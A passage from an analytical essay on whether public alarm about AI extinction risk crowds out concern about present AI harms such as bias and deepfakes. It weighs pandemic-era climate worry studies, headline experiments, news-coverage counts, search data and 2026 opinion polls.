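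Respondents to the second survey also had to choose whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future of the UK, and 43% picked COVID-19 and 42% climate change. For the world as a whole, 55% picked climate change and 33% COVID-19. These answers show how the two threats ranked in June 2020, but not whether worry about climate change had fallen, because nobody could have answered the question in 2019.

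Attention to climate change, however, did fall on Twitter. Evensen and colleagues collected almost 124 million tweets with a UK location and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell 56%, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the months after. The share was lower in every month of the later period than in any month of the earlier one. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total. If they had displaced all other subjects evenly, the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.143%, so most of the drop needs another explanation. Tweets using other words for the pandemic, such as "lockdown", would account for some of it. The youth climate strikes and the Australian wildfires also probably made the earlier period unusually busy for climate tweets.

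*Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found an even steeper fall on Facebook. The study analysed all the links that Americans shared there between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content dropped by 80% in the spring of 2020, recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again. A displaced issue can evidently regain attention when something new happens, which is some comfort for people concerned with present AI harms, since lawsuits and scandals keep producing news.

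Worry about climate change held up during the pandemic, although by some accounts it had given way in the past. Lorraine Whitmarsh, who co-wrote the UK study, had earlier found signs that the 2008 recession displaced concern about climate change. Ekinci and Van Lange cite polls in which the share of Americans who called it a very serious issue fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, although changing messages from politicians could also explain the drop. Evensen and colleagues suggest that worry held up in the pandemic because climate change had since become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If they are right, the pandemic results may not carry over fully to AI. Most people have been hearing about deepfakes and biased algorithms for far less time than about global warming, so concern about AI may be easier to displace.

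On the other hand, COVID-19 competed for people's attention far more strongly than any warning about AI has. It kept people at home for months and killed some of their relatives. If it did not reduce worry about climate change, newspaper articles about extinction probably would not reduce worry about fraud by much.

### Why tweets and surveys can disagree

Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh reached the opposite conclusion about worry. They analyzed nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). As COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and the tweets they did post about it expressed less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh took this as evidence for the finite pool of worry.

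A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), extended the data to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It scored emotions with three word lists and accounted for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and political events such as the 2020 election. Fear and anxiety in climate tweets again fell when COVID-19 surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, so any displacement seems to have faded as the pandemic became familiar.

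These findings are consistent with the surveys because the two methods measure different things in different people. Survey responses come from everyone in the sample, including people who have not thought about climate change for months, while tweets about it come only from people who already have it in mind and feel like writing about it.

A shift in attention alone can make fear seem to fall if the most anxious people shift the most. Suppose 1,000 people each tweet about climate change once a week, 400 of them fearfully and 600 calmly. A pandemic starts, and half of the fearful people begin tweeting about the virus instead. Now there are 800 climate tweets a week, of which 200 are fearful, so the fearful share has dropped from 40% to 25%. An analyst would see fewer climate tweets and less fear in them, even if all 1,000 people would tell a pollster that they were as worried about the climate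 as ever.

But surveys also have a weakness, because people may say that climate change is a grave threat without having felt anxious about it for a long time. Evensen and colleagues asked whether climate change was real and serious, and they recommend that later studies use more emotional measures. Sisco and colleagues did ask about worry itself, so their result is less open to this objection. The most natural reading of these studies is that the pandemic reduced how often people thought about climate change, and perhaps how often they felt anxious about it, without changing how worrying they considered it to be. A 2025 review, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, also calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed, and cites research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

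Ekinci and Van Lange tested whether fear changed people's actions rather than their opinions. In May 2021 they randomly assigned 402 people in the UK to read about either the threats of COVID-19 or the history of doors. The COVID-19 text made readers more anxious but did not change their environmental behaviour or intentions. A companion experiment on helping refugees also found no effect. The researchers had published their plans for both experiments in advance. In an exploratory analysis, people who felt closer to the pandemic seemed somewhat more inclined to help the environment and refugees, which fits affect generalisation better than a finite pool of worry. However, the COVID-19 text may have failed to change behaviour or intentions because readers had already lived with the virus for more than a year.

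### The experiments on AI headlines

The only large direct test for AI among these studies is Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered experiments on an online survey platform, with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 (May 2024) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK, and Study 3 (June 2024) had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

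Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, that described AI as a threat to human existence. Others saw five about AI's immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, or five about its benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening texts in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

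Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it, which Hoes and Gilardi call "capability". The researchers realised that this question might mix up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked all three questions and had every participant rate every statement, rather than one randomly chosen statement of each kind as in the earlier studies.

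The table gives the effects of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted value corrects for the number of tests, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none were true, about three would still pass an uncorrected 5% test on average.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
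|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
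| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

As intended, the headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven effects on ratings of immediate risks were also positive. Only the one from Study 1 remains significant after the correction, but most of the seven should be negative if fear of extinction used up a fixed supply of worry.

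The exception is the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale. The effect narrowly misses the 5% threshold after adjustment. Displacement would produce a fall like this, so the paper's title slightly overstates its results. Study 3 measured impact again with a larger sample and found a slightly positive effect.

The effects and P values in Study 3 imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for impact and −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood. These results are hard to reconcile with an average fall of much more than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale, which is good evidence against a large immediate effect, though a small one remains possible. Studies 2 and 3 also differ on impact by about half a point, more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 lived in the UK, and each participant rated a single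 statement about immediate risks instead of the full set. Either difference might have contributed to the gap.

In every group in Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because an existential harm would be a catastrophe for humanity. Perhaps the scale, which stops at 10, left too little room to rate such a catastrophe above a serious immediate harm.

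Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, called it a nice paper and said he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for other reasons. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that reproduces his comments, treats the finding as close to definitive and says that existential headlines clearly increased concern about immediate risks. The adjusted results show a clear increase only in Study 1. Narayanan also distinguished distraction in individual opinions, which the experiments address, from distraction among the advocacy groups that influence policy. He thought the second kind had not occurred either, but that is a judgment about politics, which surveys of newspaper readers cannot confirm.

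Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems. This is a more careful claim than the one in the paper's title.

### What five headlines can and cannot change

Participants read briefly and answered questions in the same survey, so the experiments measured an immediate reaction. Months of similar coverage could have a larger effect, a smaller one or none. People might get used to the warnings, as Twitter users seem to have done with COVID-19. They might also gradually come to think of AI mainly as an extinction threat, a change that reading five headlines is unlikely to cause.

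By 2024 the control group had also had a year to hear about the extinction statement and the pause letter. The experiments compare people who had just read five more such headlines with people who had not. If the publicity of 2023 had already lowered concern about present harms, it would have done so in every group, and the comparison would not reveal it. The high ratings for immediate risks make a collapse in concern implausible, but we can't tell from them whether they would have been higher without the publicity.

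A more serious limit is that the ratings measured worry, whereas the pandemic studies found displacement in attention. A survey that asks about bias or misinformation brings those subjects to mind, even for someone who would otherwise have been reading about rogue machines. Both findings could therefore be true of the same person, who might rate deepfakes as highly as ever but have stopped reading about them. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly count the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but regard the effects on public agendas, funding and regulators as open.

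The fieldwork also predates the warnings of September 2026 by more than two years. This may matter because Weber argued that near, concrete dangers arouse much more emotion than distant, abstract ones, so the extinction headlines of 2024 may have been too remote to displace other worries. But the pandemic was very near and concrete, and worry about climate change survived it. The events of 2026 therefore give more reason to repeat the experiments than to assume that the results would change.

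The published effects also don't show whether worry about present harms reduces worry about extinction. A reader of the blog post pointed out that the relationship need not be the same in both directions. The experiments could help answer this question, because one group read only about immediate risks and Study 3 asked everyone about existential ones.

### Making people choose

People can give every danger a high rating on a worry scale, but they often have to prioritize when they act, because a voter has one vote and a donor has a limited budget. Suppose someone rates their worry about deepfakes at 8 and extinction at 4, then raises extinction to 9 after a frightening month. Their concern about deepfakes hasn't changed, but it now ranks second. If they write one letter to their representative that year, it may be about extinction rather than deepfakes.

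Even specialists can rank their concerns about risks quite differently from how they rate the risks' severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 AI risks, the three that concerned them most over the five years to 2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth on this list but only twentieth when experts rated severity. The comparison is imperfect because the experts rated only risks in their own field but could choose from all 24. Still, the severity ratings alone would have misled a researcher about what worried the group.

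Forced choices have the opposite defect, since they can create apparent displacement. If everyone must name three concerns, a new one can enter the list only by pushing an old one out, so polls that ask people to pick their country's biggest problems need careful interpretation. In Ipsos' *What Worries the World?* (2020), 45% of people across the countries surveyed named COVID-19 that September, and some other issues, such as poverty and inequality, were moving back towards their earlier levels after the upheaval of the spring. People may have cared about poverty just as much throughout.

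Hoes and Gilardi included a ranking task in their first two studies, and asked participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development. But in the main text of their article, they report results only for capability, likelihood and impact, so their conclusion about distraction is based on ratings.

A stronger design would ask the same people both kinds of question and follow them for several months. Researchers could give volunteers news feeds, adding articles about extinction to some feeds and using the same articles to replace stories about present harms in others. Adding the articles would test whether fear of extinction reduces concern about present harms. Replacing stories would test what happens when an editor has a limited number of slots. Recording which articles people open would measure attention directly, which a survey question cannot do.

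An experiment with donations could distinguish a change in priorities from a change in total concern. If each participant had to divide $10 between a charity working on extinction risk and one working on discrimination, any gain for one would be a loss for the other. If participants could also keep some of the money, a frightened participant might give more to both. Only a drop in donations to the discrimination charity in this second version would show that fear reduced support for it even when people could give more overall.

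Weber also described a possible limit on action, as opposed to worry, which she called the single action bias. She observed that people who take one step against a danger often fail to take a second, apparently because the first relieves the feeling that something must be done. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an X-ray, for example, often stop looking and miss others. Farmers worried about global warming changed how they farmed, how they sold their crops or what they lobbied for, but rarely more than one of these. Someone who signs a petition against superintelligent machines may likewise feel that they have dealt with AI. An experiment could test this by offering everyone a petition about discriminatory software and randomly choosing half of them to receive a petition about extinction from AI first. If fewer people in that half signed the petition about discrimination, fear of extinction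 would have displaced action on a present harm, even if both groups said they were equally worried about discrimination.

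## What news coverage and search data show

In the experiments on AI headlines, people became more worried about extinction without clearly becoming less worried about bias or misinformation. News outlets, however, have limited space and airtime, so a story about one risk can displace a story about another. If fear of AGI crowds out attention to present harms, it is more likely to do so in news coverage than in individuals' concerns.

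### How coverage sets priorities

Agenda setting is the process by which news coverage or advocacy determines which issues the public and lawmakers treat as important. McCombs and Shaw published a first test of the idea in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote. They asked which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the campaign coverage of nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasters that supplied almost all of the town's political news, classifying stories as major or minor by length and position. A television story, for instance, was major if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was one of the first three.

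The more major coverage an issue had received, the more voters named it, with a near-perfect correlation of 0.967. But this result rests on only a handful of issues, and McCombs and Shaw said it did not prove agenda setting. Editors might have been following their readers' concerns, and the Vietnam War would probably have been near the top of both lists anyway. Later comparisons have mostly found correlations of 0.5 or more, which still suggests substantial influence.

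McCombs and Shaw also quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who thought the press often failed to tell people what to think but was "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Cohen's view fits the pandemic studies, in which attention to climate change fell but worry about it mostly did not.

### Competition for limited room

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, explained why only some problems get on the agenda by treating public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas each have a finite "carrying capacity", so problems and their promoters compete to get in and then to stay in, which takes sustained drama. The arenas influence one another, so success in one helps a problem in the next. *Celebrity status* reproduces a summary by Geels and Penna, who describe the result as a hierarchy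 in which a few problems become celebrities, a larger number are kept alive by professionals and activists, and most stay on the margins.

Extinction makes a more dramatic story than a biased tenant-screening program, which may harm new people every week but produces much the same story each time. An undramatic problem can still gain prominence when an event draws attention to it. Scientists' warnings about global warming, for example, attracted little public attention until the extreme heat and drought of the summer of 1988.

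According to *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992), an American network newscast had about 22 minutes without advertisements, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually carried seven or eight. Zhu doubted that the extra airtime on cable channels helped audiences keep more issues in mind, because even people who were allowed to name any number of important issues named four or five at most on average. Zhu also drew on Hilgartner and Bosk's idea that people attend first to problems that affect them directly and have only a little "surplus compassion" for the rest. If so, people who feared for their own lives would lose concern about a stranger's wrongful arrest before they lost concern about their own jobs.

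Zhu then tested whether issues take attention from each other. He used 16 polls from June 1990 to April 1991 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, and counted stories about the federal deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession on the front page of the *New York Times* and three networks' newscasts. For two competing issues, the model is:

change in P = b × (M × Q) − c × (N × P)

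If the issue is the war, P is the share of people who name the war and Q is the share who name the deficit. M and N are the amounts of news about the war and the deficit in the previous period. News about the war draws in people who were concerned about the deficit, and news about the deficit draws people away from the war.

As predicted, the war and the deficit each drew concern away from the other, with about equal strength. Contrary to the prediction, news about either one increased concern about the recession. Zhu's explanation was that reporters often speculated about how the deficit and the war would affect the economy. He counted four of the six relationships as competitive, but only two of those four were statistically significant. The three issues made up only 40% of the answers in the polls, so the model left out most of people's concerns.

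Present AI harms could resemble either the deficit or the recession. A report on extinction might increase concern about deepfakes and lost jobs if it also mentions them, but might not if it covers only runaway machines. Zhu cites research finding that coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted infections was either unrelated or mutually reinforcing. But parts of a single story can also compete for attention. After the Sewol ferry sank in South Korea in 2014, attention to the government's part in the disaster and attention to the ferry's owner displaced each other, both in the news and on Twitter.

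News coverage is close to zero-sum overall, but whether stories about AI extinction risk reduce coverage of present AI harms depends on whether AI stories compete with all other news or mainly with each other. Suppose a newscast runs 14 stories a night and covers a present AI harm once every ten nights. If an extinction story replaces one of the 14 at random, the chance that it replaces a story about a present AI harm is 1 in 140. It is far more likely to replace a story on another subject, such as flooding in Texas or a murder trial. But if the producer runs only one AI story a night, the extinction story replaces the present-harm story whenever both are available. Similarly, if a newspaper has only one AI reporter, time spent on extinction stories leaves less time for present harms.

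### Sixteen thousand articles

The broadest count of how the news covers different AI risks is by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, for 41 terms such as "ChatGPT" and "facial recognition", and found 1,218,058 articles in English from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept the 235,636 articles from national news outlets, then narrowed these to the 163,314 from outlets with a usable rating of political leaning. Their software could retrieve the text of only 42,853 of these (26%), because the rest were behind paywalls or sign-up pages, or had disappeared.

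The researchers had the language model GPT-4o pick out articles that described an effect of AI and summarise each negative effect in one sentence. This produced 47,731 sentences from 16,312 articles in 27 countries. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 sentences into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the whole collection. The researchers reported results for the six broad categories in which GPT-4o had found at least 70% of the examples they had labelled by hand.

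| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | job loss, deception, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | privacy violations, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | overreliance, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.29% | sexual deepfakes, hate speech |
| Existential | 7.24% | extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.86% | energy and water use |

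The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can describe several risks. Economic risks appeared in 25.3% of articles, more than three times as many as existential risks, and discrimination appeared in 13.0%. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news coverage focused more on tangible harms than on superintelligence. Of all the AI articles they retrieved, including those that described no negative effects, under 3% mentioned an existential risk.

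However, the categories divide risks by type, not by when the harm happens. An article predicting that AI will take over most office work in ten years counts as societal, and so does one about workers a company has already replaced. The existential share therefore measures how often extinction came up, but we can't assume the rest covers present harms.

The classifier also made mistakes. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true cases it found, was 0.60 out of 1. It did better on existential risk, finding about 36 of the 38 sentences that the researchers had put in that category, but it wrongly added about 12 others. If it made similar mistakes throughout, the true share of articles would be nearer 6% than 7%. The instructions to GPT-4o, as printed in the appendix, also appear to contain an error. They give "existential threats" the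 definition of ethical risks, such as unequal access to AI. The model seems to have classified sentences by the category's name rather than by that definition.

The missing articles are harder to correct for. Outlets with strict paywalls barely appear in the sample, and nobody knows whether they wrote more or less about extinction. The sample includes only English-language articles and no outlets from Latin America, and 43% of the retrieved articles came from the United States.

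### Why a small share does not settle the question

If each of the roughly 1,180 articles that mentioned existential risk had replaced an article about another AI risk, coverage of the other risks would have been reduced by about 7%. Many of those articles probably discussed other risks as well, so the average loss would be smaller. This limits the distraction argument, because it is hard to argue that articles about extinction directly displaced a large part of the coverage of other AI risks over the whole period.

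But 7.24% is an average over 34 months, and the share could have varied widely from month to month. As an invented example, suppose that 600 of the 1,180 articles appeared in two months of 2023, when the outlets published 1,200 articles about AI risks. Existential risk would then have been in half the coverage for those two months and in under 4% of it for the rest of the period, while the overall share remained 7.24%. If a parliament was choosing the subjects of an AI bill in those two months, the average would greatly understate how much of the relevant coverage mentioned existential risk.

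An article's prominence matters for the same reason. McCombs and Shaw separated major stories from minor ones, but Allaham and colleagues counted an article that led the front page the same as one that mentioned extinction in its last paragraph. Existential risk could have had 7% of the articles but a much larger or smaller share of the front pages.

Their figures also pool the whole period, so they do not show whether coverage of discrimination fell when coverage of extinction rose. Even with monthly counts, measuring the effect of the alarm would require an estimate of what coverage would have been without it, because the number of articles about discrimination can hold steady while their share of a growing total shrinks.

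### Differences between countries and outlets

Existential risk appeared in the largest share of articles in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and the smallest in Africa. The share in North America was 6.7%. Across all regions, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. The figure for right-leaning outlets in Oceania was 23.1%, but the sample contained very few of them.

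A later study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), analysed 12,385 articles from the same period in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time the researchers used seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o sorted the sentences much more accurately, with an average F1 score of 0.90 on 300 that the researchers had labelled by hand. However, they could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they wanted.

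The AI risks that news outlets emphasized differed by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles but 25.1% of Israeli ones. Malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, got the most coverage in British and Australian outlets and the least in American ones. So a claim about what "the media" neglect may not hold in every country.

The study has no separate category for existential risk. The nearest is safety failures and limitations, which appeared in 20.0% of American articles. This isn't directly comparable with the 6.7% for North America in the earlier study, because the newer category also includes chatbots that break easily or don't work well. Within this category, left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about weak systems, for example ChatGPT's crude guardrails, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about systems powerful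 enough to cause mass harm or extinction.

Right-leaning outlets described discrimination or toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. This is the opposite of what we would expect if writing about extinction left outlets with less room for discrimination. But the two groups covered different complaints. Right-leaning outlets objected to Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour and to answers they considered unfair to conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant after a facial recognition error. The higher percentage therefore doesn't show that right-leaning outlets gave more coverage to harms such as wrongful arrest. Right-leaning outlets also supplied only about 460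 of the American articles, and their politics probably explain these choices better than a shortage of space does.

### Searches and followers in 2023

News coverage reflects editors' choices, and Wolfe and colleagues warn that policy scholars used to confuse it with public attention. Search data come closer to the public's own choices. Erich Grunewald looked at Google searches from the beginning of 2022, before and after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues cited Grunewald's 2023 data against the distraction argument. Grunewald works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people who focus on existential risk than to their critics.

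A simple comparison of searches has an obvious problem. A popular new chatbot makes people search more for everything to do with AI, so searches for extinction and for algorithmic bias can rise together even if neither affects the other. Grunewald therefore assumed a causal model in which general interest in AI affects both. In a simple linear form it is:

Y = βX + γA + u

Grunewald estimated how much an increase in interest in existential risk changes interest in topics such as copyright when interest in AI generally stays the same. Crowding out would make this effect negative. The estimates cover 14 topics, people and organisations, and are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 is fairly small, about enough to move a topic from an average week to one with more interest than 62% of weeks.

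| Search topic | Estimated effect of existential risk | 95% interval | Change in searches after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

The last column compares the months after the alarm with the months between ChatGPT's launch and the alarm. Of the 14 intervals, ten include zero, two are entirely positive and two are entirely negative. Grunewald identified copyright as the possible exception to a reassuring pattern, but thought it uninformative because most searches for copyright have nothing to do with AI. The estimate for "AI ethics", a topic much closer to the dispute, is small and negative.

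Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations, but if the model is right, they would have risen further without the interest in extinction.

Grunewald called the evidence weak because the model is probably wrong. The model assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affects both X and Y. A televised hearing with one witness on extinction and another on facial recognition would violate this assumption and make β too high. School holidays could make β too low if students stopped searching for "AI ethics" just as the extinction statement was in the news. As a check, Grunewald estimated the effect on searches for people who warn about existential risk, which should be positive. It was +0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but only +0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky and −0.1 for the safety researcher Paul Christiano. Strangely, the estimated effect was larger for Bender, who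 dismisses the idea of extinction from AI, than for Yudkowsky, who has spent decades promoting it.

Perhaps people looked Bender up because of the quarrel. The same explanation could apply to Grunewald's figures for Twitter, where critics of extinction talk gained followers at least as fast during and after the alarm as before it. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan all had sudden jumps in followers at around that time. These numbers are evidence against the fear that extinction talk would silence its critics, but much weaker evidence about attention to present harms, because someone who follows Bender to watch an argument about superintelligence may never read about wrongful arrests.

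The surge in searches for existential risk was also brief and had subsided by late 2023. Grunewald's data therefore cover one short period of alarm and can't show what effects a longer one would have.

### September 2026

The alarm of September 2026 was a more demanding test. Existential risk had become what Hilgartner and Bosk call a celebrity among social problems. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) reported that worries about AI wiping out civilisation and launching cyberattacks had "reached a boil" in offices and at dinner tables. Two days later, Lennard complained that people who talked of an apocalypse were asking others to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, described AI as the consensus top story on the three big American networks' evening newscasts. Bonilla writes for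 NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the media, and accused ABC and NBC of joining a campaign for regulatory capture while crediting CBS with more nuance, but the claim about which story came first is easy to check.

Being the top story is evidence of prominence, which the count of 16,312 articles was not, but it doesn't show what the newscasts left out. Nobody seems to have published a count of that month's coverage by type of risk. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that coverage of the debate left readers "uncomfortably short on answers", a judgment about its quality. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, analysed 12,924 English-language articles published since 2022 in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found North American stories about AI especially cautionary. But they sorted the articles by the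 moral of the story rather than by type of risk, and a cautionary story can be about extinction or about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

The missing study would not be difficult. The warnings came within a few days, so researchers could list every story on the main newscasts and front pages for a month before and after, and check whether reports on deepfakes, discrimination and data centres became rarer or whether coverage of elections and sport shrank instead. Comparing outlets that covered the warnings heavily with outlets that covered them little would help separate the warnings' effect from that of other events at the time.

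American searches for "super intelligence" tripled in the same autumn, according to *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026). President Trump had started using the phrase as a new name for AI, so the October rise in searches is not good evidence of a second wave of existential worry.

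## How framing changes public concern and support for rules

Americans were uneasy about AI before the warnings of September 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults that June, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years was 71%, up from 64% in 2024.

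The overall "more concerned" share jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly moved since. ChatGPT and the extinction warnings both reached the public around then, so we can't tell from the timing which of them caused the jump. Between 2024 and 2026, however, the share rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

Gallup asked a differently worded question and found a different trend. In its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey run with Bentley University, the share saying AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The two pollsters agree on jobs, with 79% of Gallup's respondents expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years.

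Anthropic (2026), a company that sells AI, commissioned the largest survey. YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 how much each of 20 possible harms worried them. Job loss worried 64%, becoming dependent on AI for thinking 56%, and misinformation 52%. No other harm worried a majority. More people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Anthropic has a stake in how people see these dangers, and its announcement promotes the company's own policy proposals. But it also reports the unflattering result that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology.

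### What a question about extinction measures

The September warnings prompted several polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) may draw on the same poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

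Pollsters who ask in other ways get much lower numbers. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people choose up to three threats from a list as the most likely causes of human extinction. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) had people name three causes without a list. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports how many voters thought extinction from AI was likely. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers technology in general.

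| What people had to do | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Say how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | 73% concerned |
| Say how likely AI was to wipe out humanity | an earlier YouGov poll, US | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Say how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race | YouGov, US, March 2026 | 41% concerned |
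| Say whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct | The Argument, US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Pick up to three likeliest causes of extinction from a list | YouGov, US, August 2025 | 16% picked AI |
| Name the three likeliest causes with no list | Rethink Priorities, UK, 2024 | 9% named AI |

Wording clearly matters a lot, though it doesn't explain every gap in the table, because the dates and countries also differ. In the earlier YouGov poll, 25% of Americans called an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. When YouGov asked people to choose up to three causes, 2% picked aliens. Many people will agree that a frightening event is possible when a pollster brings it up, even if they would never have mentioned it themselves.

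"Concerned" is also ambiguous. One person may mean that extinction is fairly probable, and another that it would be terrible, however improbable. A system that could "potentially threaten" survival is also a much weaker idea than one that ends the human race. The 41% in March and the 73% in September therefore do not show a 32-point surge.

Repeating the same question is a better way to measure change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In late 2025, however, Anthropic found little partisan disagreement on most of its questions.

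Quinnipiac also repeated a question that bears on the distraction argument. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. At the end of September, after weeks of talk about extinction, the share was 53%. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the alarm doesn't seem to have reduced people's worry about AI's effect on their own lives. This isn't conclusive, because the share had risen 11 points in the year to March and might have kept rising without the alarm. The question also covers daily life as a whole, so concern about one harm, such as discrimination, could have fallen without changing the result.

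Even when alarm was highest, 52% of respondents said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

### Worry that does not decide votes

Salience is how much an issue counts when people vote or rank problems. Someone can be worried about AI and still vote entirely on the cost of housing.

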